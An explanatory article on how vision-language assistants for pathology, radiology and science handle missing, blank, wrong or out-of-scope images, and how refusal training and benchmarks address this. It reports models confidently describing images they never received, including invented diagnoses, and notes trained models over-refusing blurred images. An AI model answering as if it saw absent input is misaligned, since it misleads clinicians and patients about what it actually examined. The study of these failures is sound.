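# Training medical and scientific vision-language assistants to refuse out-of-scope images and requests with missing inputs

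## How a vision-language assistant receives an image and learns from examples

A vision-language model is a language model that accepts images as well as text, so a user can attach a photograph, chart or scan, ask about it, and get a written reply. Developers have adapted these models to single fields, especially medicine, where one assistant may serve only pathologists and another only radiologists. A specialized assistant will also receive requests it should decline, such as a question about a holiday photograph sent to a pathology tool, or about a scan that never arrived. Refusal training adds examples of such requests to the training data, each paired with a reply that declines. What the model can learn from these examples depends on what input it receives when an image is missing or wrong, and on what its earlier training rewarded.

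### From picture to tokens

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It looks up a vector, called an embedding, for each token and uses the whole sequence of vectors to compute a probability for every possible next token. An image has to become vectors of the same kind before the model can use it. *Vision–language foundation models for multimodal medical image understanding and report generation* (Mehmood, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes a design for medical assistants that hold a dialogue, in which an image encoder and a projector convert the image into these vectors and the language model writes the reply.

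The image encoder is usually a vision transformer. As Hartsock and Rasool (2024), in *Vision-language models for medical report generation and visual question answering*, explain, it treats the image as a sequence of small patches, flattens each patch into a vector and adds information about where the patch sat. The resulting features do not yet fit the language model, so a projector converts them. In LLaVA, an open model that Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Instruction Tuning*, introduced, the projector is a single matrix $W$:

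$$H_v = W \cdot Z_v$$

Here $Z_v$ holds the encoder's features and $H_v$ holds vectors of the same length as word embeddings. Many later models replace the matrix with a small two-layer network. The language model then handles the image vectors and word embeddings in the same way. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) describes the patch vectors in the open Qwen2.5-VL models as entering the context like any other token's embedding.

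In Qwen2.5-VL, the number of visual tokens depends on the size of the image, not on what it shows. According to the *Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report* (2025), the encoder cuts the image into patches at steps of 14 pixels, and the projector then merges each block of two by two patches into one visual token. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes the same merging scheme. An image of 560 by 560 pixels therefore yields 1,600 patches and 400 visual tokens in Qwen2.5-VL.

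Suppose that a user asks "What grade is this tumour?" and that the question takes up $m$ text tokens. The language model then receives one of these sequences:

| What the user's software sends | What the language model receives |
|---|---|
| The question and a slide image | $v_1, \dots, v_{400}, t_1, \dots, t_m$ |
| The question alone | $t_1, \dots, t_m$ |
| The question and an all-black image | $b_1, \dots, b_{400}, t_1, \dots, t_m$ |

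A placeholder in the prompt marks where the visual tokens go, as *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) describes for LLaVA. When no image arrives, the software normally writes no placeholder, and the prompt has no visual tokens. Nothing in the model raises an error, and the language model continues whatever sequence it gets. The experiments in *Seeing without Looking* (2026) deleted up to three quarters of the image tokens at random, in models that included LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen3-VL, and fed in the rest. The only sign of a missing image is that words such as "this tumour" have no visual tokens to refer to.

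The encoder processes a blank image, such as a black square, like any other picture and returns 400 nonzero vectors. These encode a uniform dark field, so the model can in principle use them to recognise that the picture is black, but they contain no information about a tumour.

Researchers sometimes treat an absent image and an all-black image as the same input. Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, use the symbol $\varnothing$ for both the absent image in their theory and the all-black image in their training data. In a model of the Qwen2.5-VL type, a black image produces visual tokens and an absent image produces none, so the two inputs share only the text. A model that has learned to decline after 400 black-image tokens has not yet been trained on a sequence without visual tokens, and only a test can show whether it will also decline then.

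A model can also perform worse without visual tokens on questions that need no picture. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Missing-Modality Gap*, gave the same text-only multiple-choice exam questions to LLaVA-1.5 and to Vicuna, the language model inside it. LLaVA-1.5 answered 39.77% correctly, compared with 53.87% for Vicuna. It was also far more overconfident, with a calibration error (the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy) of 0.42, compared with 0.20 for Vicuna.

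In another test, Kim and colleagues replaced photographs with written descriptions, and accuracy fell from 88.29% to 72.30%. When they attached a new picture generated from each description, accuracy rose to 84.36%. They take this as a sign that the model relies on the mere presence of a visual signal. That is plausible, though an image generator also fills in typical details that a description leaves out, and some of those will happen to be right. The loss of accuracy when text replaces images is probably not inherent in the design. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* describes four stages of initial training, the last three of which mixed plain text with image data, and reports better text performance than comparable text-only models in several cases.

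Some models differ from the layout in the table. Llama-3.2-11B-Vision, which Ahmed and colleagues tested, uses cross-attention. Separate layers give the language model access to the image features, and the token sequence contains only text even when there is an image. Qwen3-VL keeps the visual tokens in the sequence and also adds image features to the first three layers of the language model.

### Instruction tuning and its loss

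Instruction tuning is further training on pairs of requests and desired replies. For each pair, the model computes how probable it finds the desired reply, token by token, given the image and the request. Training then adjusts the weights to make that reply more probable. The quantity that training lowers, the loss, is the sum of the log-probabilities with its sign reversed:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{i=1}^{L} \log p_\theta(x_i \mid V, Q, x_{<i})$$

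Here $V$ is the image, $Q$ the request, $x_1, \dots, x_L$ the tokens of the desired reply, $x_{<i}$ the reply tokens before position $i$, and $\theta$ the weights under training. If the model gives the three tokens of a reply probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, the whole reply has a probability of 0.36 and a loss of about 1.02. Raising the first two probabilities to 0.9 lowers the loss to about 0.32. As Liu and colleagues specify for LLaVA, only the assistant's side of the conversation counts towards the loss, so the model is conditioned on the image and the request but not trained to predict them.

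The loss formula has no term for whether the model used the image and no special term for refusals. A refusal is a string of tokens, like a diagnosis, and the loss scores both the same way. Developers can therefore teach refusals just by writing examples, without changing the architecture.

The loss is a sum over the combinations of image and request in the training set, so other combinations contribute nothing to it. Ahmed and colleagues state as a formal proposition that the standard loss does not depend on what the model would reply when the image is absent or is not one that the question is about. The model therefore learns nothing directly about such inputs. Ordinary training still affects its replies to them, because the same weights handle every input, but unless someone writes examples of declining, no example pushes those replies towards declining.

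LLaVA tended to answer "yes" to yes/no questions, which *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023) attributes to a lack of such questions in its training data.

LLaVA's training set also shows that good data can leave out refusals. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4 write 158,000 examples from the captions and object positions of everyday photographs, without seeing the photographs. For the conversations, they asked for answers in the tone of an assistant that sees the picture, and they kept only questions with definite answers. Keeping only those questions is sensible for quality, but it also removes questions whose correct answer is that the picture does not show what was asked about.

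Full training updates billions of weights. To avoid this, many developers use low-rank adapters, which leave a large weight matrix fixed and add to it the product of two thin trainable matrices. At rank 8, which Ahmed and colleagues use, an adapter for a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 65,536 trainable weights, while full training would update almost 16.8 million.

### Assistants for one field

Li, Wong and colleagues (2023) built *LLaVA-Med*, a biomedical assistant from Microsoft, by further training LLaVA, a general model, in two stages on figures from biomedical articles. The first stage used 600,000 figures with their captions, and the only instruction was to describe the image. The team froze the encoder and the language model and updated only the projector. The second stage used 60,000 images from chest X-rays, CT, MRI, microscope slides of tissue and photographs of whole specimens. GPT-4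 wrote conversations about these images from the captions, again without seeing them. In this stage, the team updated both the projector and the language model. The two stages took less than 15 hours on eight graphics processors.

Li and colleagues then asked 193 new questions and had GPT-4 grade the answers relative to its own, which it wrote using the captions. The general LLaVA scored 36.1. The score fell to 23.3 after the first stage and rose to 50.2 after the second. Li and colleagues attribute the drop to the first stage training the model only on captioning, which weakened its ability to follow other requests. GPT-4's grades are a rough measure, but the drop is large, and the first stage changed only the projector. Narrow training data can evidently damage abilities that the data don't cover.

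In both stages of LLaVA-Med's training, every request comes with an image from the biomedical literature, so no example pairs a question with an image from elsewhere or with no image. The problem is greater for a holiday photograph, because LLaVA-Med starts from the weights of LLaVA, which had already learned from 158,000 examples to give full, friendly answers about everyday scenes.

Outside medicine, Liu and colleagues trained a version of LLaVA on ScienceQA, a collection of multiple-choice science questions with worked explanations. The model writes out its reasoning before picking an answer, and in combination with GPT-4 it reached 92.53% accuracy. Some ScienceQA questions come with an image and others with a passage of text, so the training included requests without visual tokens. But those requests needed no picture, and the desired reply was always an answer. The text-only data in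 Qwen3-VL's training are likewise of little help, because a model trained on many requests without images learns that they are normal. To learn to decline, it needs requests that mention an image when there is none.

"Domain-limited" in this sense describes an assistant's purpose. Mehmood and colleagues class LLaVA-Med as a "domain foundation" model. That label describes how broad the model's training was and doesn't indicate what it will refuse. Developers have to limit an assistant's replies by other means, such as writing refusal sentences into the training data, as the developers of the pathology assistant PathChat did in 2024.

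### How invalid inputs arise

Most missing images result from software faults or users' oversights. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) lists several causes: an upload fails, a user forgets the attachment, a program that calls the model omits the file, or a larger system of cooperating programs and models loses it along the way. The language model then receives the text, such as a question about "this X-ray", but no visual tokens. The models that Asadi and colleagues tested mostly answered anyway. A software fault can also produce a blank image, for example when a program cannot decode a scan and passes on an empty frame instead.

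A model can receive the wrong image without any technical failure. Ahmed and colleagues mention outdated screenshots and misrouted studies, in which one patient's images end up in another's record. In both cases, the visual tokens are all present and look normal. If the question is about a feature the wrong scan lacks, a careful model can notice the conflict. But if a doctor asks whether there is fluid around the lung, and the record holds somebody else's chest X-ray, the question fits the image. A model that reads the image correctly will then make a wrong statement about the patient. Only a check of the patient's identity can reveal this error, because no training on images and questions can teach a model to detect it.

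A user who sends the assistant a holiday photograph usually wants to see what the tool will do. The picture is intact and "What do you see here?" is a fair question, so the model may have all the evidence it needs to answer truthfully. The reason to decline is that the photograph falls outside the assistant's purpose, which the model can know only from its training or its instructions.

Asadi and colleagues and Ahmed and colleagues name these routes but do not report how often each occurs, so ranking them by importance in hospitals or laboratories is guesswork for now. Ahmed and colleagues point out that the person or program that checks a radiology report, if anyone does, has often not seen what the model received. Such a checker cannot tell from a fluent report that the image never arrived.

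## Out-of-scope, missing, blank and wrong inputs: definitions and boundary cases

A model has to make different comparisons to recognise a holiday photograph, a failed upload, an empty frame and a scan of the wrong organ. The examples in this table assume a pathology assistant.

| Kind of input | Definition | What the model must compare | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out-of-scope image | An image from outside the assistant's field, whatever the user asks about it | The image with the field | A photograph of a dog |
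| Missing input | An image or file that the request refers to but that never arrived | The wording of the request with the presence or absence of visual tokens | "What grade is this tumour?" with no attachment |
| Blank image | An image that arrived but carries no content | Nothing, because the image alone is enough | An all-black picture |
| Wrong image | A real image that does not show what the question asks about | The image with the question | A liver slide with a question about a lung biopsy |

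### Recognising each kind

A request that arrives without an image has a missing input only if it refers to one. *I Don't Miss You, but I Do* (2026) examines whether models can tell which inputs their answers depend on. In some of its tests, the experimenters withheld one input and also removed it from the list of inputs in the instructions. The remaining prompt was complete, so a model that answered it did not overlook a missing input.

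When an image is missing, the only clue is in the wording of the request, and some requests make the absence easier to detect than others. *OneScene-Bench* (2026), which tests whether models can combine several views of one scene, includes a run without any images. Gemma-4-31B-IT refused 293 of 300 spatial reasoning questions but only 21 of 700 counting questions. Three other models, including Qwen3-VL-32B, refused no questions. Since every question lacked its images, Gemma's uneven refusals must come from differences between the questions. One plausible reason is that any number looks like an answer to "how many".

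A good reply tells the user what is missing. *JMed48k* (2026), a collection of questions from Japanese medical licensing exams, tested a range of models on the questions with the figures removed. In a small fraction of cases, GPT-5-family models left the answer field empty and explained that they could not answer without the figure. A user who reads this knows to attach it. "I cannot view images" would be a worse reply from a model that can view them, because the user may give up.

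A blank image can be identified without comparing it with the question. Miah, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *Detect Before You Leap*, screen for blank and noisy images using pixel statistics, such as how much the grey values vary. Other images have some content but too little to answer the question. A scan of the bare glass beside the tissue isn't black, but it can't be used to grade a tumour. A few questions are about the blankness itself, such as why a file looks black, and the assistant should try to answer these.

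Whether an image is wrong depends on the question. Ahmed and colleagues pair each training question with a substitute image from the same domain, and consider the pair invalid only if the substitute does not show what the question asks about. Their audit found 2 of 3,000 pairs in which the substitute plausibly did show this. By the same rule, a misrouted chest X-ray that fits the question is not a wrong image. Replies to wrong images from the same domain are also hard for people to judge. Two annotators disagreed on 46 of 140 such replies, compared with 13 of 140 replies to blank images.

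Whether a wrong image counts as in-domain or out-of-domain depends on how a study defines its domains. In *MedVH*, Gu, Yin and colleagues (2024) asked models questions about chest X-rays but replaced the right image with either a different type of medical image, such as a retinal image, or an X-ray of another organ. An X-ray of another organ is in-domain if the domain is radiology, but out-of-domain if the domain is chest radiography. Miah and colleagues treat each of ten datasets as a domain, and two of these, Chest VQA and ReXVQA, cover chest radiology. Unless their sampling ruled it out, an "easy" mismatch, which uses an image from another domain, could therefore replace one chest X-ray with another.

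### Scope and relevance

An out-of-scope image can match its question, as when a user sends a pathology assistant a photograph of a dog and asks "What breed is this?" A liver slide sent with a question about a lung biopsy is in scope but useless for answering the question. A photograph of a dog sent with the same biopsy question is both out of scope and useless for answering it. In this last case the user has probably attached the wrong file by mistake, and the assistant should point that out.

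Asadi and colleagues define a mirage as an answer that describes visual input the model never received, without expressing uncertainty or acknowledging an assumption. A hallucination, by contrast, is an invented detail within an otherwise real task, such as a false citation in an essay. Ahmed and colleagues extend the term "mirage" to blank and wrong images, but their main measure does not count a reply that truthfully describes an unrelated picture. A pathology assistant that correctly names the breed of a dog in a photo has ignored its scope without producing a mirage by this measure, so a low mirage rate is not evidence that an assistant stays within its field.

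The same applies to training. Ahmed and colleagues pair wrong images only with questions that do not fit them. When an everyday picture fits its question, they want the model to answer. Their trained model replies "beer" to "What type of drink is this?" over a photograph of bottles, and they count this as correct. Such training does not teach a model to decline the dog photograph. To learn scope, the model needs either examples of refusals to clear, answerable questions about everyday pictures or an instruction that sets the limit.

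### False premises

A false-premise question assumes something untrue about a valid image. For example, "Where is the pleural effusion?" assumes there is fluid around the lung, so its premise is false if the patient's X-ray shows none. The best reply corrects the mistake, which counts as an answer rather than a refusal because the image shows that the premise is false.

Gu and colleagues tested such questions separately from swapped images. GPT-4V did exceptionally well on swapped images but fell short on questions about findings that the X-ray did not show. They attribute the difference to medical knowledge, since telling one organ or type of image from another takes very little of it and noticing that a specific finding is absent takes much more.

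In an earlier test, *Hallucination Benchmark in Medical Visual Question Answering* (2024), GPT-4 Turbo scored similarly on fake questions (72.93%) and swapped images (72.37%). These scores don't rule out such a gap, because the fake questions included nonsensical and factually incorrect ones, some of which a model can spot from the text alone.

A model cannot always distinguish a false premise from a wrong image. If a doctor asks "Where is the effusion?" about an X-ray that shows none, the input is the same whether the doctor is mistaken or the software has delivered another patient's scan. A good reply therefore states that the image shows no effusion and suggests checking that it is the right X-ray.

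Datasets often mix the two. According to *Dr. No* (2026), UNK-VQA makes questions unanswerable by replacing a noun, changing an attribute or mismatching the scene, and the correct choice is always "Unanswerable". A score on that option alone doesn't show whether a model detected a bad question or a bad image. Unsolvable Problem Detection, another benchmark, has a separate category for questions that don't fit their image. The negative examples in the training set LRV-Instruction are about objects missing from a valid image.

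Some questions have no false premise but still go beyond what a valid image can show. *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (Suresh, Dayal and colleagues, 2026) uses a benchmark called MoHoBench, which includes not only questions with false premises but also ones that depend on outside context, are subjective or philosophical, or contain vague descriptions. Uploading the image again would not help with any of these.

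### Poor images and harmful requests

A poor-quality image shows the right subject, but not clearly. Blur or glare may hide one detail and leave the rest readable, so a model has to judge quality in relation to the question too. *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* (2025) gives models the same instruction, not to guess, whether evidence is hidden, too small, blurred, cropped out or absent. That is sensible for deciding whether to answer, but a medical assistant should also tell the user whether to send a sharper copy or a different image.

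A sharp image from the right patient is still the wrong input if it doesn't show what the question asks about. *How Medical VLMs Underutilize Their Vision Encoders* (2026) tested MedGemma-4B, an open medical model, on 200 skin images with the main lesion covered. When asked for a diagnosis, the model gave one in 88% of cases, defaulting to basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer. When told to describe the lesion before deciding, it abstained in 72% of cases, up from 12%. The description probably helped because it made the model check whether the image showed the lesion.

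Models that have learned to decline can also treat a poor-quality image like a wrong one. Ahmed and colleagues blurred valid images and used them to test a version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B that they had trained on blank and wrong images. The model's abstention rate rose from 22.2% to 74.8% as the blur increased. Many of the added refusals may be justified, since heavy blur destroys evidence. But the model had learned to give only two explanations, that the image is blank or that it does not show what the user asked about, so users would not learn from either that they need a sharper copy.

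Harmful requests raise a different concern, which is what could happen if someone acted on the answer. The *LingSante MedGuard Technical Report* (2026) introduces LingSante MedGuard, a guardrail for this concern that checks whether a medical response is safe, compliant and ethical.

Suresh and colleagues sort refusals by whether the stated reason is insufficient visual evidence, safety, or neither. In this scheme, "I can only help with pathology" would count as a generic refusal, even though it gives a specific reason. An evaluation of a domain-limited assistant needs a separate label for out-of-scope refusals.

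### Where these inputs fall among refusals in general

*Cannot or Should Not?* (von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues, 2024) divides language model refusals into 16 categories under two headings. "Cannot" covers requests the model lacks the information or ability to fulfil, and "should not" covers requests that a rule forbids.

A missing input belongs to Von Recum and colleagues' category Missing Context, which covers well-formed requests that lack necessary information, such as a request to fix an error in a program when the user hasn't supplied the code. A blank image also fits there, because the file doesn't contain the necessary information. A wrong image has features of both Missing Context and Invalid Premise, the category for contradictory or malformed instructions. If a user asks about "this lung biopsy" but supplies a liver slide, the biopsy is missing and the request contradicts the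 image. The scheme allows this overlap, since a refusal can belong to several categories.

Out-of-scope images best fit the category Chain of Command, which covers requests that the developer has prohibited in a system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation. This is a "should not" category, although a question about a dog's breed is harmless. An assistant that learned its limits in training may have no system prompt, so it doesn't strictly meet the definition, but it declines for the same reason. Von Recum and colleagues removed this category from the data they used to train and test their refusal classifiers, partly because most public instruction-tuning datasets contain no system prompts. Classifiers trained on the remaining data may therefore be unreliable at detecting scope refusals.

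Their "Modalities" category covers models that lack the necessary channel, such as a model that cannot produce images. It would apply to a text-only model that receives a slide, but not to a vision-language model whose user forgot the attachment.

### Boundary cases

**Rat tissue.** PathChat is an assistant for human pathology (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2024, *A multimodal generative AI copilot for human pathology*). A slide of rat liver is therefore out of scope, although it belongs to pathology. If the user says the tissue is from a rat, the assistant should decline to diagnose and explain that it covers only human tissue. If the user doesn't say so, the model may fail to detect it, because rat and human tissue can look much alike in a small field of view. PathChat's developers also filtered animal pathology out of the training data, so the model had little chance to learn the difference.

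An X-ray sent to a pathology assistant is also out of scope, and much easier to recognise. The assistant should decline and say that its field is pathology. The same X-ray would be a normal input for LLaVA-Med, whose training included chest X-rays.

The case is harder if a pathologist attaches both a slide and an X-ray and asks for a diagnosis. Radiology can be relevant to pathology, and Lu and colleagues gave PathChat clinical context that included radiology findings as text in some of their tests. The best reply is a partial answer in which the assistant interprets the slide, says that it did not use the X-ray, and asks for the radiology findings as text.

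**A phone photograph of a microscope screen** is in scope if it shows tissue, because scope depends on what the picture shows. The image is probably of poor quality, with glare, distorted colours and perhaps the edge of the monitor. If the relevant features are readable, the assistant should answer and mention the limitation. If the question depends on fine detail that the photograph has lost, it should ask for the original image file. It should not reply that it only handles pathology. A model that has learned to refuse everyday photographs might make this mistake if it reacts to the monitor instead of the tissue.

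If a user writes "Describe a typical lung adenocarcinoma" without attaching an image, the assistant should answer in full, because "typical" makes this a request for general knowledge and no input is missing. Lu and colleagues included 83,232 text-only instructions in PathChat's training data, so requests without an image are part of its normal use. "Describe this lung adenocarcinoma" refers to an image, so the assistant should ask for it. "Describe the lung adenocarcinoma" could mean either. The assistant can then give a short general description and add that no image has arrived, which is a minor inconvenience at most, whichever meaning the user intended.

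A user may ask about "this tumour" three turns after sending the image, so the model has to look for the image in the whole conversation. Checking only the newest message for an attachment would wrongly report a missing image. Lu and colleagues trained PathChat on conversations in which each reply depends on all earlier turns. If the software still passes on the visual tokens from the earlier turn, the input is valid and the assistant should answer. If the user has sent two slides with different tumours, the assistant should ask which one they mean.

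The software may also have dropped the image to save space, while the user can still see it on the screen. The assistant's earlier description of the tumour may remain in the conversation as text. The assistant can repeat a grade from that description if it says where the grade comes from. It needs the image again for anything new, such as a count of dividing cells.

A user writes "Here are the four slices" but only three arrive. PathChat turns each image into 128 visual tokens and joins them in sequence, so the model receives 384 tokens instead of 512, with nothing to mark the gap. The model can detect the missing slice only by comparing the number of images with the number in the request, so it cannot detect it if the user never mentions four.

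*RefusalBench* (2025), a test for text models that answer from search results, includes a similar case in which a question asks for the average salary at a company, but the results give the salaries of only two of its fifty employees. The benchmark classifies this as a case for refusal, separate from cases where the information is entirely absent. Refusal is right here because the average depends on all fifty salaries, but some questions can be answered at least partly from incomplete inputs. If the user asks whether any slice contains tumour, one positive slice is enough to answer yes, but if all three are negative, the fourth could still contain tumour. If the user asks for the highest grade, the three slices establish a minimum. The assistant should report what the three slices show, ask for the fourth, and draw no conclusion that the fourth could change.

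## How often models answer without the image, and why

Several teams have asked vision-language models about images without attaching them. The share of confident answers ranged from 9% to nearly 100%, depending on the model, the questions and the wording of the prompt.

### Phantom-0

Asadi and colleagues built Phantom-0, a set of 200 open-ended questions with no images, ten in each of 20 categories, including chest X-rays, microscope slides, birds, circuit diagrams and licence plates. One question is "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?" The team sent each question with no other instructions, except when it could be read as a general-knowledge question, such as one about the phase of the moon. In those cases, they added a sentence telling the model to answer from the image.

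The models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and included GPT-5, Gemini-3-Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. On average, they described nonexistent images in response to more than 60% of the questions. Newer versions sometimes did so more often than older ones. When asked to identify the tissue on a missing slide, GPT-5 named kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 named heart muscle, and both listed structures as evidence.

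GPT-5 also served as the judge. It checked whether each reply mentioned a missing image or expressed uncertainty, and every reply that did neither counted as a mirage. This rule also counts empty replies and refusals for other reasons, so the rates may be somewhat too high. Ahmed and colleagues later used the same judging prompt with a smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, and compared its verdicts with human labels. GPT-4o-mini overcounted mirages on wrong images but agreed well with the human labels on blank ones, which are closer to the Phantom-0 setting. Judging errors alone are therefore unlikely to explain a rate above 60%.

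The rates rose further when Asadi and colleagues added a common instruction to base statements on the visual evidence in the data. Most models then produced mirages for 90% to 100% of the questions. The instruction is meant to keep answers tied to the image, but it also implies that there is one. A false note that the message had one attachment also raised the rates.

Models noticed missing images more often in the companies' own chat applications than through the programming interface. Asadi and colleagues suspect that the applications have extra safeguards, but the false attachment note defeated these as well. Developers who build a medical assistant on the programming interface therefore can't assume it will notice missing images as often as the chat application does. A standing instruction such as "You will receive a pathology slide" could also make mirages more likely, because if an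 upload fails, the instruction is false in the same way as the attachment note.

### Invented diagnoses

Asadi and colleagues also looked at which diagnoses Gemini-3-Pro invents when the image is missing. They asked it to describe an image and give a final diagnosis for a skin mole, an electrocardiogram, a brain MRI, a chest X-ray and a pathology image, collecting 200 replies for each. "Normal" and replies with no diagnosis were among the most common results, but diseases together outnumbered them. Frequent ones included melanoma, carcinoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment. A patient whose photograph failed to upload could be told that they have skin cancer.

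Models can also invent normal findings. GPT-5 reported clear lungs and no acute abnormality when asked to interpret a chest X-ray it had never received. A doctor who relied on that report might miss disease.

Every prompt in the diagnosis experiment falsely stated that there was one attachment, so the results apply best to software that tells the model an image is attached but fails to send it. Without that statement, Gemini-3-Pro would probably have noticed the missing image more often. The skew towards disease may come partly from the prompts' references to "my" scan or mole, because people who ask for a diagnosis often have a reason to worry.

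### OpenAI's missing-image test

OpenAI removed all the images from CharXiv, a benchmark of questions about charts in scientific papers, and tested whether its models would still answer. Its earlier model o3 gave confident answers about the missing charts 86.7% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5 (*Introducing GPT‑5*, 2025).

The difference between the two models probably comes from training. OpenAI explains in the GPT-5 system card that it removed important content from some training requests, including the image that a question was about, and rewarded the model for admitting that it could not do the task. The CharXiv test measures almost exactly this skill, so 9% may be too optimistic for other kinds of missing input.

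Asadi and colleagues also tested GPT-5, so this training does not explain why their results look so much worse. OpenAI's 9% is for GPT-5 with extended reasoning, while Asadi and colleagues included versions with little or no reasoning as well. OpenAI counted only replies it classified as deceptive, whereas Asadi and colleagues counted every reply that mentioned neither a missing image nor uncertainty. The CharXiv questions are all about charts, and Phantom-0 covers many subjects. Separating these effects would require running both sets of questions on the same model with the same judge.

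Results from Ahmed and colleagues show how much the questions matter. They put 4,751 questions from ten datasets to Qwen2.5-VL-72B, Llama-4-Scout, GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, once with the images and once without. The table gives averages over the five models for seven of the datasets. The last column gives the accuracy gained from the image, in percentage points.

| Dataset | Format | Answered without image | Declined | Empty reply | Gain from image |
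|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA (microscopy) | Multiple choice | 86% | 0% | 14% | 3 |
| MedXpertQA-MM (expert medicine) | Multiple choice | 80% | 3% | 17% | 1 |
| ReXVQA (chest X-rays) | Multiple choice | 75% | 13% | 12% | 13 |
| PathVQA (pathology) | Yes/no and open | 49% | 37% | 14% | 18 |
| VQA-RAD (chest X-rays) | Yes/no and open | 48% | 36% | 16% | 36 |
| DocVQA (documents) | Mostly open | 39% | 43% | 19% | 77 |
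| TextVQA (text in photographs) | Mostly open | 33% | 49% | 18% | 75 |

Most of the empty replies came from GPT-5.5, which returned nothing for 79% of the questions without images. It also returned nothing for 38% of the questions with images, so the missing image cannot be the only cause. The 128-token reply limit may have cut the model off before it wrote anything.

The format of the questions mostly explains why the models appear to decline when they most need the image. Within each format, multiple-choice or open, Ahmed and colleagues found almost no relation between how often the models answered and how much the image helped. Models seem more inclined to answer when given a list of options, whether or not they can see anything. A doctor using a pathology assistant rarely supplies such a list, so the PathVQA row is a better guide to that setting than the MicroVQA row.

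Some earlier medical tests gave the model a wrong image instead of no image. In a 2024 hallucination benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo scored about 72% on swapped images. It could compare a real picture with the question, so this score is weak evidence of how it handles a failed upload.

### Accuracy without images

Models can often give the right answer without the image. Asadi and colleagues ran four models on six benchmarks with and without the images or video frames. Without the visual input, the models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on average, with medical benchmarks at the upper end of the range. The prompts told the models that they had an image and usually required them to choose an answer, so the test measures how well the models can answer from the text alone, not how readily they decline.

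Some of the accuracy that models keep without images comes from lucky guesses. GPT-5.1 answered 877 of 2,000 MedXpertQA-MM questions (43.9%) correctly without images, compared with 65.5% with them, so it kept about two thirds of its accuracy. Each question has five options, so random guessing would get 20% right. If 20 points are subtracted from both scores, the share that GPT-5.1 kept falls to about half.

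Asadi and colleagues also claim that every model's accuracy without images was greater than its gain from adding them. Their own counts for Gemini-3-Pro contradict this. It answered 37.9% of the MedXpertQA-MM questions correctly without images and 77.8% with them, a gain of 39.9 points. The counts for MicroVQA show the same mismatch. These counts may come from a separate run.

The team then removed every question that at least one of three models had answered correctly without the image. This removed about three quarters of the questions in MicroVQA, MedXpertQA-MM and MMMU-Pro, a test of university-level subjects. The text may give away fewer answers than that, because if three models guess at random among five options, at least one is right 49% of the time. When Ahmed and colleagues applied the same rule to their five models, it flagged 61% of the multiple-choice questions, fewer than the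 70% they would expect from random guessing. It flagged only 17.5% of the open questions, where a lucky guess is much less likely.

Asadi and colleagues report the strongest result, which luck cannot explain. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small language model that cannot receive images, on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA with the X-rays removed. On held-out questions, it outperformed all the large vision-language models they compared it with and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. The base model came out about nine months before ReXVQA, so it is unlikely to have seen the answers before this training.

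The small model cannot read X-rays. It learned patterns in how the dataset's questions, options and answers fit together, and the radiologists had no such training. A vision-language model trained on the same data could also learn these patterns, and would then score well without making much use of the X-rays.

Asadi and colleagues also tested whether GPT-5.1 behaves differently when told that the image has been removed and asked for its best guess. Its accuracy fell on all three benchmarks. Across 30 subjects in MMMU-Pro, it did worse in 23, better in five and the same in two. The researchers conclude that the model works in a different mode when it responds as if an image were present, and that this mode makes fuller use of patterns in the questions.

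That is possible, but the new prompt also asked the model to explain its choice, so the drop could come partly from that extra instruction. The team tested only GPT-5.1. The experiment does show that benchmark designers who ask a model to guess will miss some of the questions it can answer without the image.

### What a model loses by ignoring the image

Ahmed and colleagues trace mirages to the training loss. In their first proposition, they compare the best possible model that uses the image with the best possible one that ignores it.

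Let $Q$ be the question, $V$ the image and $A$ the answer. The entropy $H(A \mid Q)$ measures how uncertain the answer is when only the question is known, and $H(A \mid Q,V)$ measures how uncertain it remains when the image is known too. Entropy is also the lowest average loss that any model can reach with the same information. If the true answer probabilities are $p$ and the model predicts $r$, its average loss is

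$$H(p) + \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, r)$$

The second term measures how far the prediction is from the truth. It is never negative and is zero only when $r = p$. The best model that uses the image therefore has an average loss of $H(A \mid Q,V)$, and the best model that ignores it has an average loss of $H(A \mid Q)$. The difference is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}} - \mathcal{L}^{*} = H(A \mid Q) - H(A \mid Q,V) = I(A;V \mid Q)$$

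The quantity on the right is the conditional mutual information, which is how much the image adds to the information the question already gives about the answer.

Suppose that a training set contains the question "Is there a fracture?" and that the answer is "no" 90% of the time. A model that ignores the image does best by giving "no" a probability of 0.9 every time. Its average loss in bits is

$$-0.9\log_2 0.9 - 0.1\log_2 0.1 \approx 0.47$$

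If every X-ray determines the answer, a model that reads them perfectly has a loss of zero, so looking at the image can reduce the loss by at most 0.47 bits per question. If "yes" and "no" were equally common, it could reduce the loss by up to one bit.

The saving is smaller when the images are hard to read. Suppose 20% of the X-rays look suspicious and half of these show a fracture, while the other 80% are clearly normal. The answer is still "no" 90% of the time. A model that uses the image has no loss on the normal X-rays and a loss of one bit on each suspicious one, which averages 0.2 bits across all the X-rays. Using the image now saves only 0.27 bits.

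The proposition is correct, but it is narrower than Ahmed and colleagues' summary that the training loss cannot identify whether a model uses the image. Whenever the image adds information, the model with the lowest loss uses it. The proof shows that a model can ignore the image and still come close to that minimum if the questions are predictable. It assumes that models can represent any answer probabilities, and it compares the best possible models without following how they are trained. Ahmed and colleagues note that it doesn't show that training will produce a model that ignores images.

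They suggest that training might do so because the language model has already learned from huge amounts of text. It can predict many answers from the question from the start, which leaves little error for the visual part to correct. This explanation is plausible, but it is a hypothesis and not part of the proof.

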